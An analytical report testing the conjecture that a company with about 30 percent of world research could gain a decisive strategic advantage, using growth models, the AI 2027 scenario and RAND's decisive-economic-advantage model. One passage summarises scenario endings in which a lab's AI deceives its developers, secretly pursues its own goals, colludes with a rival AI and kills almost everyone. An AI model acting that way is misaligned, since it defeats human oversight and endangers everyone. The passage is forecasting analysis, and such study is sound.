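Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead was about thirty years of progress at the speed of the industrial era. Economic growth gives a rough idea of how much progress that is. Jones (2016) reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that American output per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, which compounds to 1.81 times over thirty years. Total world output gives different figures. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, it grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1998, and by 1.6 percent a year in the earlier period that began in 1820.

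Under the equations, a leader that needs m times as many ideas as its rivals requires a share of research equal to (m − 1)/(2m − 1). For exactly twice as many ideas, the share is one third.

| Measure of progress | Growth per year | Growth over 30 years | Research share that gives this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person in western Europe and the United States, 1820–1900 | 1.24% | 1.45 times | 24% |
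| American output per person since 1870 | 2.0% | 1.81 times | 31% |
| American output per hour, 1948–2013 | 2.5% | 2.10 times | 34% |
| World output, 1950–1998 | 3.9% | 3.15 times | 41% |

A 30 percent share gives 1.75 times as many ideas, slightly less than the doubling that thirty years of growth at 2 to 2.5 percent would bring. The two are surprisingly close, given that Kokotajlo offered the 30 percent figure without any calculation. World output is probably the worst of the four measures, because it also rises with population.

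But the match holds only if doubling output takes twice as many ideas. If it takes four times as many, the leader needs a ratio of four, and the required share rises to 43 percent. Output per hour also grows for reasons other than new ideas, although those seem to matter less. In Jones's accounting for the period since 1948, better education and other changes in the workforce contributed 0.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of growth, and the residual, which economists attribute mostly to technology, contributed 2.0.

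The thirty-year figure is also uncertain, even apart from whether the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. In an August 2025 discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo suggested that a twenty-year lead in military technology had arguably been decisive during the last century, and proposed forty years for anyone who thought twenty was too few. At 2 percent growth, twenty years corresponds to a research share of 25 percent and forty years to 35 percent.

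A bigger problem is that the leader needs time to reach 1.75. With a 30 percent share, it has 1.25 times as many ideas as its rivals after public ideas have doubled once, and 1.52 times as many after three doublings. If ideas normally double in about thirty years, they would double only once in a three-year takeoff at ten times the normal speed. The company would end at 1.25, well short of every figure in the table. At a hundred times the normal speed, ideas would double ten times in three years, and the company would reach 1.74. So the model supports the conjecture much better at the fast end of Kokotajlo's range, as the arithmetic of the 2019 essay did.

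Even a lead of the right length might not give a small company enough strength. A commenter on the 2021 review proposed half of the world's economic output as an upper limit on what a conqueror would need, because with more than that it could probably win by brute force. If output rises in proportion to ideas, a company with 1.75 times as many ideas as everyone else would still need 36 percent of the world's workers and machines to produce half of the world's output. The commenter expected that there were easier routes, such as persuasion, but neither he nor Kokotajlo could say how much of an advantage those would require.

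### When secrets leak

So far the leader has kept every secret. Suppose instead that a fraction L of its hoard becomes public in each period, whether through theft, departing staff or rivals making the same discovery. The equation becomes

dx/dt = a + (a − b − L)x − Lx².

The term is squared because a leak both shrinks the leader's hoard and adds to its rivals' stock. As the hoard grows relative to public knowledge, this term eventually outweighs all the others, so the leader's advantage now has a limit, whatever its share of research. The advantage levels off at the following ratios.

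| Leader's share of research | No leaks | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| 40% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.44 |
| 50% | no limit | 2.79 | 1.62 |
| 60% | no limit | 4.00 | 1.84 |

With L at 0.5, an idea stays secret for two periods on average, about as long as rivals with 70 percent of the research would need to quadruple their ideas on their own. Even when secrets last that long, a company with 30 percent of the research gets only 1.29 times as many ideas as its rivals. To get twice as many, it would need a share of (1 + 2L)/3, or two thirds. If secrets lasted only one period on average, it would need to do all of the world's research.

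The result depends on how fast secrets leak compared with how fast research moves. In the 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo repeated his view that leaks and spying wouldn't speed up along with research, and said the same of taking apart competitors' products. If he is right, a tenfold speed-up in research cuts L from 0.5 to 0.05. A company with a 30 percent share then goes from having 1.29 times its rivals' ideas to having 1.62 times, and one with 60 percent goes from 1.84 to 6.3 times.

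Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could affect economic growth, disagreed. He pointed out that someone copying a product starts with clues that its inventor didn't have, and he saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying. Kokotajlo had been picturing human engineers trying to understand something built by superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed that the copiers would have good AI of their own. Kokotajlo accepted that if other countries had equally capable AI, copying might speed up almost as much as research.

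Davidson's assumption fits the 30 percent conjecture better. If a company does 30 percent of the relevant research, others do the remaining 70 percent, and they will presumably also be using capable AI. Kokotajlo's assumption fits a leader so far ahead that its rivals no longer count as competitors, but such a company would already have the lead that the conjecture is supposed to explain.

He was less sure of this in 2021. He expected leaks to speed up less than research, but he didn't know whether this would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than it had been in the past.

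### Stronger and weaker returns to ideas

The equations have also assumed that doubling a company's ideas doubles the speed of its research. This is an elasticity of 1, in the terms that Cunningham and colleagues use for the returns to ideas. Let p be that elasticity, and suppose again that nothing leaks. Then

dH/dt = a(P + H)^p

dP/dt = bP^p.

If p is greater than 1, a company doesn't need half of the research to pull away without limit. Its advantage keeps growing as long as a(1 + x)^p is greater than bx. The tightest point comes when x is 1/(p − 1), and a company that gets past it can't be held back. This gives the condition

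a/b > (p − 1)^(p−1) / p^p.

The company needs 42 percent of the research at p = 1.1, 37 percent at p = 1.2, just over 30 percent at p = 1.4, and 20 percent at p = 2. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore about right if doubling the ideas makes research roughly 2.6 times as fast.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws a similar contrast for countries. Countries that all grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If growth rates keep rising for long enough, the leader could end up producing over 99 percent of the world's output. Forethought argues that a leading country could reach that share only if it tried hard.

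But a company's lead in ideas can grow without limit while its lead in time stays small. With a 30 percent share and p = 2, the leader's ideas become infinite in the equations when its rivals have about 61 times as many as they started with. No real stock of ideas can become infinite, but in the equations the rivals' ideas do so only 1.6 percent later than the leader's. If it took the rivals five years to reach that point, the leader would get there about a month before them.

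If two identical companies keep everything to themselves and one started a month earlier, they stay exactly a month apart however fast their research accelerates. The lead that Amadori and colleagues describe can therefore keep widening in capability without widening in time. A month might be enough for a cyberattack, if one were possible, but not for building a drone factory.

A period of strong returns may also end. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI progress as the result of two opposing trends, AI's growing contribution to research and the growing difficulty of further progress. In this model, improvements can amplify one another for a while, but the effect fades as researchers exhaust a given approach. A new approach may restart it.

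If p is 2 while public ideas double three times, the company with 30 percent ends up with twice as many ideas as its rivals. If p then drops to 1, the ratio starts falling back toward 1.75. The company has to use its temporary advantage, or extend it by other means, before the extra public ideas shrink it.

One commenter on the 2021 review asked what would happen if ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Kokotajlo hadn't modelled this. He believed they do, and thought this probably didn't strongly contradict his model. In the equations, it means a value of p below 1, which changes the results considerably. At p = 0.5, a 30 percent share gives the leader 1.53 times as many ideas as its rivals. Even a company with 60 percent levels off at four times as many, instead of pulling away without limit. To get twice as many, a company needs 41 percent of the research instead of 33 percent.

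The evidence for now favours these less dramatic values, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the combined feedback in AI research is below 1. With p below 1, growth also slows unless the world keeps adding researchers or computing power. A takeoff could still happen, but these outside inputs would have to drive it, and a company's position would depend heavily on how much of them it could buy.

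### If nobody publishes

In the basic model, the leader's rivals publish all their discoveries and the leader uses them. By 2026 the leading AI companies were keeping many of their methods secret, so the opposite case also matters. If p is 1 and every company keeps all its discoveries secret, each company's ideas grow at a rate set by its own research capacity. The most productive company then pulls away from each of the others whatever its share, so it no longer needs 50 percent or even 30 percent.

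A company with a larger share may take a long time to pull ahead. A company with 30 percent of the world's research gains a factor of two over a rival with 20 percent in about seven periods, but a company with 12 percent needs about 69 periods to gain as much over a rival with 11 percent. Two rivals with 16 percent each could also agree to share everything, and their common stock would then grow faster than that of the company with 30 percent.

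Secrecy also slows everyone down. Working alone, a company with 30 percent of the research multiplies its ideas by 1.35 each period, compared with 2.7 when everyone shares ideas. Burtsev gets a similar result from a more detailed model, in which he compares three laboratories that mostly keep their improvements to themselves with three that exchange them freely. The gaps between the closed laboratories grow gradually, and the first of them takes about 6.1 years to go from human-level to superhuman AI. The same step takes 2.8 years in the open group, even though Burtsev gives that group 20 percent less research effort. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and doesn't offer them as forecasts.

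Burtsev's explanation is that a group of laboratories can have self-reinforcing progress even when none of them could have it alone. Suppose each improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.2 at each of two others. The total is 1.1, so progress is self-reinforcing. If the leading laboratory then keeps its improvements to itself while still using everyone else's, each improvement at the other two leads to only 0.9 further improvements at those two, and self-reinforcing progress stops everywhere, including at the leader.

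A company that hoards its research can therefore slow the takeoff it hoped to profit from. This hardly matters when the company's share is small, because the rest of the world carries on without its contributions, but it could matter a great deal at 30 percent. Public knowledge would then grow more slowly, and the company would rely on its own research for more of its progress.

### Which kind of lead matters?

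Another commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world should depend on a company's lead in ideas, since the time needed for a decisive lead was supposed to shrink as progress sped up. Kokotajlo said "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He suspected that it would be better to measure the lead in ideas than in time. He thought a historical pattern would be good evidence for this if the number of years needed for a decisive lead had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year, but he knew of no such data.

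The ratio of ideas is a more sensible measure than the number of extra ideas. In the basic equations, the number of extra ideas grows forever along with the total, even for a company that does 1 percent of the world's research, so it can't be the right measure. While ideas grow at a steady percentage rate, the ratio also gives the lead in time, counted in doublings. The ratio and the lead in time diverge when growth accelerates, as in the case where the leader had infinitely many ideas and a lead of one month. Which of the two matters then depends on whether the company can act on its ideas as fast as it has them.

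It also depends on what the ideas are about. The commenter who had asked about harder ideas distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. Different capabilities draw on different fields, and a field often advances quickly at first, then slows down. The commenter expected companies to pull ahead in different capabilities at different times, and couldn't imagine them all ending up in the same place.

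Kokotajlo partly agreed, but suggested the surges might average out. If taking over the world requires many different capabilities, one company will be ahead in some and behind in others, and overall power could remain fairly evenly spread. He wasn't sure, and thought this was important to forecast.

Under the equations, the effect of a 30 percent share could depend heavily on how it is divided between fields. In a simple case, relevant research consists of two fields of equal size, AI software and military hardware, and neither speeds up the other. If nothing leaks, a company with 30 percent of each ends up with 1.75 times its rivals' ideas in both. A company with 60 percent of the software research and none of the hardware research also has 30 percent of the total, but its software lead grows without limit and it has no lead in hardware.

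An AI company is much more likely to resemble the second of these. The commenter pointed out that software is unusual because turning an idea into a working capability takes very few resources, which is why an AI lead could grow so quickly. But to threaten anyone strategically, the company would eventually have to turn that lead into capabilities outside software, where putting ideas to use takes far more resources.

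## A company that automates its research first

A company could come to do most of the world's AI software research by being the first to automate it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how this might happen. Its leading company is a fictional American firm called OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

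In the scenario, OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that helps with AI research. The scenario gives the resulting speed-up at each stage, and its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects the leading company's share of the world's AI computing power.

| Date in the scenario | Speed-up of OpenBrain's research on algorithms | OpenBrain's share of world AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
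| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | 9% |
| End of 2026 | 2 times | 14% |
| January 2027 | 3 times | 14% |
| March 2027 | 4 times | 16% |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 16% |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 18% |
| September 2027 | 50 times | 18% |

A speed-up of 10 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in ten weeks without AI. Algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress and growth in computing power for the rest, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall AI progress about five times faster.

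OpenBrain's share of computing power rises because Dean expected the leader's stock to grow 3.4-fold a year and the world's stock to grow only 2.25-fold. His figures imply that the leader had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives for OpenAI that year. The scenario rounds OpenBrain's share in August 2027 up to 20 percent, and gives China 10 percent and all American companies together 70 percent.

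So OpenBrain doesn't reach 30 percent of the world's computing power by itself. Its share of research is probably larger, because its AI is better. The scenario doesn't give that share. A rough estimate can assume that OpenBrain, DeepCent and five American rivals would all progress equally fast without AI, and ignore everyone else. In March 2027, AI makes OpenBrain four times as fast. If it makes the other six 1.5 to 2 times as fast, OpenBrain does 25 to 31 percent of the research, close to Kokotajlo's figure.

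By August, OpenBrain does research 25 times as fast as it would without AI, and DeepCent 10 times as fast. The American rivals have just released AI approaching what OpenBrain had in January, which suggests that they work about three times as fast as they would without it. On these figures, OpenBrain does half of the research with a fifth of the computing power. Its share may be smaller, since the rivals could have better models that they haven't released.

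The scenario's takeoff is much faster than the one in the conjecture. It lasts about nine months, from March to December 2027, although the co-authors thought progress up to five times slower or faster was plausible. At the slow end, the takeoff would last nearly four years.

### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

A software intelligence explosion happens only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated both in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to the scenario. They divided the takeoff into three stages, judged how long human researchers would need for each with a fixed supply of chips, and then judged how much AI would speed up the work.

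| Stage | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Rough time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best human coder's level to the best human AI researcher's | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.3 months |
| From there to AI vastly better than any human at AI research | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 2.9 months |
| From there to AI vastly better than any human at everything | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.6 months |

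In the first row, the AI matches the best human coders and researchers in skill and is far faster and cheaper. The last column is this report's own simple calculation, the human time divided by the geometric mean of the two speed-ups. Each stage is about five times as hard as the one before, but the speed-up grows by more than that, so the stages get shorter.

If AI's contribution grew only fivefold at each stage, every stage would take about four months and the takeoff would not accelerate. If it grew threefold, the stages would take about 5.5, 9 and 15 months, so the takeoff would slow down and last almost two and a half years.

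Kokotajlo and Lifland were very unsure about these numbers. Their 80 percent range for the human time in the last stage ran from 2.4 years to a million years. In their simulations, the whole takeoff took a median of about a year, but their range for the end date ran from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

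*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, approached the same problem through the returns to past research. If AI does all the research and software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of software, because each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. Eth and Davidson concluded from the record of human research on algorithms that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

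This is another form of the runaway condition from the earlier equations. Cunningham and colleagues' lower estimate, which puts the combined feedback below 1, describes research that AI has only partly automated. Both results could therefore be right, but nobody has yet observed fully automated research.

The speed of research also depends on computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast. Its research on algorithms still goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because coding is just one part of the work. If coding took 80 percent of a project's time and experiments took the other 20 percent, even instant coding would make the project only five times as fast.

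OpenBrain responds by giving experiments more of its chips. In Dean's projection, experiments' share of the company's computing power rises from 4 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in late 2027, while running the AI researchers never takes more than 6 percent. He called this part of the forecast a best guess. If he is right about the bottleneck, a company with plenty of AI researchers can still fall behind for lack of chips. In the scenario, a lack of chips is also the main reason for DeepCent's slower progress after it gets hold of one of OpenBrain's models.

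### How the forecasts have changed

The co-authors have revised their dates several times. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such advanced AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. Early in 2026, the project moved back towards earlier dates, and Kokotajlo brought his median forward from late 2029. In the project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted to delay it.

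The reason for the December revision matters more to the 30 percent conjecture than the dates do. The forecast moved later largely because AI was expected to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. That would leave the leader with a smaller share of research when the takeoff begins. If OpenBrain's speed-up in March 2027 were 2 instead of 4, and each of its six rivals had a speed-up of 1.5, OpenBrain would be doing 18 percent of the research.

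### How a fixed lead becomes a wider gap

In 2026, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain, which is working at about 1.5 times normal speed, so the gap equals nine months of normal progress on algorithms. China then steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind. But OpenBrain has spent those two months working at 10 to 25 times normal speed, so the technological gap has grown to 20 to 50 months of normal progress.

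A formula shows how much a fixed lead in time can be worth as progress accelerates. Suppose a company's capability at time t is

C/(T − t),

where C sets the scale and T is the date at which the formula would give infinite capability. A follower on the same path three months later has a capability of C/(T + 3 − t), with time counted in months. Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

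1 + 3/(T − t).

Six months before T, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower. Three months before T it is twice as capable, and one month before T it is four times as capable. If both companies' capabilities instead doubled every six months, a three-month lead would always make the leader 1.41 times as capable.

In reality, progress must slow down or stop at some point. In the next table, C is 6 and nobody can get beyond a capability of 12.

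| Date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months before T | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |
| 3 months before T | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 month before T | 6 | 1.5 | 4 times |
| Half a month before T | 12 | 1.71 | 7 times |
| 1 month after T | 12 | 3 | 4 times |
| 2 months after T | 12 | 6 | 2 times |
| 2.5 months after T | 12 | 12 | none |

The leader's advantage peaks when the leader reaches the ceiling. The leader is at least four times as capable as the follower for two months, and at least twice as capable for five. If the ceiling were twice as high, the advantage would peak at 13 times instead of 7, but the follower would still reach the ceiling three months after the leader. A company that needs a fourfold advantage to take over the world would therefore have to act within two or three months.

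The AI Futures Project gives an example of how quickly research could hit such a limit. If the cost of training a model of a given ability normally halves every year, and AI makes this research 100 times faster, the cost halves every 3.65 days. If only five to ten halvings are possible before progress levels off, the whole advance takes 18 to 37 days. A company two months ahead could finish before its rival had begun. For a few weeks, it could train models for between a thirtieth and a thousandth of what its rival paid. The rival would have the same methods two months after the leader did.

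The limit on algorithmic progress may also rise. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's AI is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. It is also approaching the limits of its design, so it starts work on a successor with a different design. If the leader keeps finding new approaches before its rivals exhaust the old ones, the gap may never close completely. Otherwise, the leader has to use its temporary lead in algorithms to gain a more lasting advantage, such as more chips.

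### Taking over the other companies' chips

The scenario has two endings, and in one of them OpenBrain loses its lead in software but gains an enormous lead in computing power. OpenBrain discovers that its best AI has been deceiving it, shuts that AI down and trains a safer but weaker one. The old model made research 70 times faster, while the first safer version makes it only 20 times faster. DeepCent has caught up in software by December 2027.

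Meanwhile, the president invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. According to the AI Futures Project, this raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. The United States has another 20 percent, but it is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

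The extra chips matter more because the two companies' AI is about equally good. In the past, brilliant researchers could sometimes make up for having fewer chips, but by this point AI does all the AI research in both countries. China fears that the United States will build a permanent lead and considers going to war to prevent it.

By then, five to ten technology executives, some from OpenBrain's former rivals, run the project together with five to ten government officials, including the president. The rivals' leaders accepted the merger partly because it gave them places in the project. OpenBrain has well over 30 percent of the world's computing power, but it gave up much of its independence to get that share, because a government that has to provide the chips can also decide who controls them.

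In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and DeepCent is three months behind in November 2027. The merger never gets beyond a contingency plan, and OpenBrain still doesn't end up in control. Its AI secretly pursues its own goals and reaches an agreement with DeepCent's AI, and the system the two AIs create together later kills almost everyone. The co-authors chose both endings, so neither is evidence against the conjecture. But in this one the AI gains the decisive advantage instead of the company that built it, a possibility the conjecture leaves out.

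### A slower takeoff with three companies

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed ways to slow American AI development, including a cap on the risk each company may take. It contains a numerical example closer to the conjecture, with three leading companies and an 18-month takeoff. The takeoff begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The economist Li Gan built models on this example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

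| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Delay the leading country can afford | about a year | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe if the government caps the risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
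| Time for computing power to double | 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Research speed at the end of the takeoff, with the same chips | 10 times the initial speed | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a one-month head start on a company's odds of winning the market | 8% better | fitted by Gan |

None of these numbers was measured from the companies, and Gan says they aren't estimates. The 18 months could easily be wrong. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months. Each forecast also gives a one in ten chance of it taking much longer, more than 3.6 years in the lowest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the highest.

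The year of delay is the time a rival country would need to catch up if the leading country stopped improving its AI, not one company's lead over another. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is currently four to eight months ahead. The rival would presumably need longer than that to catch up because it is progressing more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. By the definition of a lead in time used here, the lead is therefore about a year, but three American companies share it.

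In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of research. Halving a company's research computing power lengthens its takeoff from 18 months to 22.1. So if one company had 30 percent of the world's research computing power and its closest rival had 15 percent, and they started level and shared nothing, the leader would finish about four months ahead. Against a rival with 7.5 percent, it would finish less than nine months ahead.

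Even leads of that size would leave a large capability gap at the finish. In Gan's takeoff, the second half of the progress on his capability index happens in the last three months. When the leader finishes, the rival with half its research computing power is only 44 percent of the way along the index. With equal numbers of chips, the leader's AI would then do research about 3.6 times as fast as the rival's. The rival would reach the same point four months later, unless the leader had found a way to stop it.

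How much a head start is worth commercially is even less certain. With the value that Gan fitted, a company three months ahead of two equal rivals has a 39 percent chance of winning the market, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A year's lead raises its chance to only 55 percent. But Gan chose that value so that the companies in his model would put half their computing power into research, and he had no data on what a head start had been worth to an AI company.

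## RAND's model of when an early lead grows by itself

Gan had to assume how much a head start is worth. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a model to answer the more basic question of when a head start grows and when it fades. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback makes a leader's early gains grow by themselves, until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

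This is an advantage in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political power. He cites Kokotajlo's 2019 essay but not the 2021 correction.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can do any job a human can. It tracks the gap between the blocs in technology (how productive their AI makes them), deployment (how widely they use it) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy to run it). When investment responds slowly, it also tracks the gap in other capital, such as factories.

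Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With x for the technology gap, z for deployment and h for hardware, and slightly simplified symbols, the main equations are

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0).

| Term | What it stands for | Range of the coefficient, per year |
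|---|---|---|
| φ | the leader's temporary head start in technology | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁x | the technology gap's effect on itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β × min(z, h) | what the leader learns from the extra AI it actually has in use | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | the leader's temporary head start in deployment | 0 to 1 |
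| ρx | wider use of AI because it works better | 0 to 1 |
| λ₂z | the follower catching up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ × max(z − h, 0) | the drag on deployment when hardware can't keep up | 0.1 to 0.9 |

When the leader earns more than the follower, it can build more data centres, which widens the hardware gap. The gap narrows as the follower builds its own. If investment responds quickly, a leader with twice the technology and twice the effective labour of the follower ends up with four times the income. If investment responds slowly, the leader takes years to gain some of that advantage.

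### Why the size of the lead doesn't decide the outcome

Once the head start is over, φ and ξ drop out. If there is enough hardware, the gaps close only when two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0

λ₁ × λ₂ > β × ρ.

The sum must be negative for the gaps to tend to shrink on their own. The products in the second condition measure the strength of catching up relative to the strength of a loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. If the flywheel is strong enough, the leader pulls away even though each gap would close without it. If λ₁ is positive, the second condition always fails because λ₂ is negative.

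For example, suppose each gap would shrink by about 20 percent a year on its own, so λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2. Let β and ρ be equal, and the leader start equally far ahead in technology and deployment. Its lead in each then changes as follows.

| Lead at the start | Lead after 20 years if β and ρ are 0.1 | Lead after 20 years if β and ρ are 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 times | 1.001 times | 1.08 times |
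| 1.10 times | 1.01 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.50 times | 1.06 times | 20 times |

Even a large lead nearly disappears in the middle column, while every lead grows in the right-hand column, including one of 1 percent. There, the size of the initial lead affects only how long the gap takes to reach a given level. In this example, a gap that starts one tenth as large takes 23 years longer.

A bloc can lose its lead in technology if it is too far behind in deployment. With β and ρ at 0.3, a bloc that starts 10 percent ahead in technology but 20 percent behind in deployment eventually ends up behind in both.

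So Sytsma's model contains no threshold like Kokotajlo's 30 percent. In the idea-sharing equations, a hoarder needed half of the research to pull away without limit when returns to ideas were 1. In Sytsma's model, a bloc with 51 percent of the research could pull away if feedback were strong, and one with 90 percent could lose its lead if diffusion were stronger than feedback. Sytsma holds the coefficients constant, but a large share could change them, since a leader that makes most of the discoveries has less to learn from others and may find it easier to keep secrets.

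A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily save the follower. It slows deployment, but a richer leader can buy its way out of the shortage faster. With fast investment, this loop runs away if

β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ),

where μ is how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap and λ₃ is how quickly the hardware gap closes otherwise. Sytsma chose values of μ to correspond to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of output on AI infrastructure each year. If λ₁ and λ₃ are −0.2 and β is 0.9, a very strong learning effect, the loop runs away once μ passes 0.036, or about 3.6 percent of output. Sytsma's figures put spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at roughly 0.4 percent of world output. With β at 0.2, the leader would have to spend 10 percent, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation.

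### Where the figure of 0.5 comes from

The most important number in the simulations is the highest value that λ₁ can take. Sytsma had no historical case to measure, so he calculated it as

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

The 1.4 is the current rate of software progress, assuming AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months. The 4 is how many times faster this progress would be if AI automated the research, which comes from Eth and Davidson's range of 3 to 6. Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed. The 0.5 is the share of software progress assumed to improve the technology that matters to the economy. The 0.25 is the share of the extra speed assumed to survive as a lasting gap after the follower has copied what it can. With the other values unchanged, a speed-up of 3 gives 0.35 and a speed-up of 6 gives 0.88.

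The factor of 0.25 is the hardest to defend, because choosing it means assuming much of the answer the model is supposed to produce. If the follower could copy 90 percent of the extra progress instead of 75 percent, the result would be 0.2.

Sytsma's equation also uses the result in a way that doesn't match the calculation behind it. The calculation gives the speed at which a leader with automated research pulls away from a follower without it, and that speed doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is. But the equation multiplies λ₁ by the gap, so the two agree only when the gap is exactly 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. The equation gives much slower growth than the calculation for a leader 10 percent ahead, and faster growth for a leader a hundred times ahead, who would gain a further tenfold every year.

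The calculation fits φ, the temporary head start, much better, because it covers the period between the leader automating its research and the follower doing the same. If the follower is six months behind, a rate of 0.5 a year makes the leader's technology about 1.3 times as good as the follower's. The calculation doesn't show whether that lead then grows.

A better estimate of λ₁ would start from how much faster research goes when the technology is better. In terms of the earlier equations, if the two blocs have equal resources, λ₁ is roughly (returns to ideas − 1) × (growth rate of software) − (rate of diffusion). If automation has raised the growth rate to 5.6 a year and the returns to ideas are 1.2, feedback contributes about 1.1 to λ₁. With returns of 0.9, it contributes −0.6, and the gap closes even without diffusion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns below 1 for partly automated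 research, which suggests that λ₁ is negative.

The rate of diffusion can also determine whether the lead grows or shrinks. Sytsma based his slower rates on how quickly research results lose their value, typically about 15 percent a year, and his fastest rate is 0.30. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap between two countries every month, which is a rate of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the contribution of 1.1 would be too small for the leader to pull away. Gan didn't measure diffusion either, but chose the rate so that a follower six months behind would take a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries.

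### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain coefficients at random from their ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. He focused on runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader that far ahead could spend a tenth of its income on hardware, and that would be ten times the follower's entire output every year.

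| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

As the stability conditions imply, a longer head start made almost no difference to how often the gap closed. It did make a 100-fold gap more likely, partly because the longer head starts put the leader far ahead from the outset. With average draws and fast investment, a two-year head start in technology and deployment would give the leader about seven times the follower's income even without any feedback, compared with 1.3 times for a three-month head start.

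In the remaining runs, 16 to 38 percent depending on the conditions, the gap was growing but stayed below 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma's definition counts these runs as decisive economic advantages, but a 30 percent lead after two decades would not be very decisive in practice.

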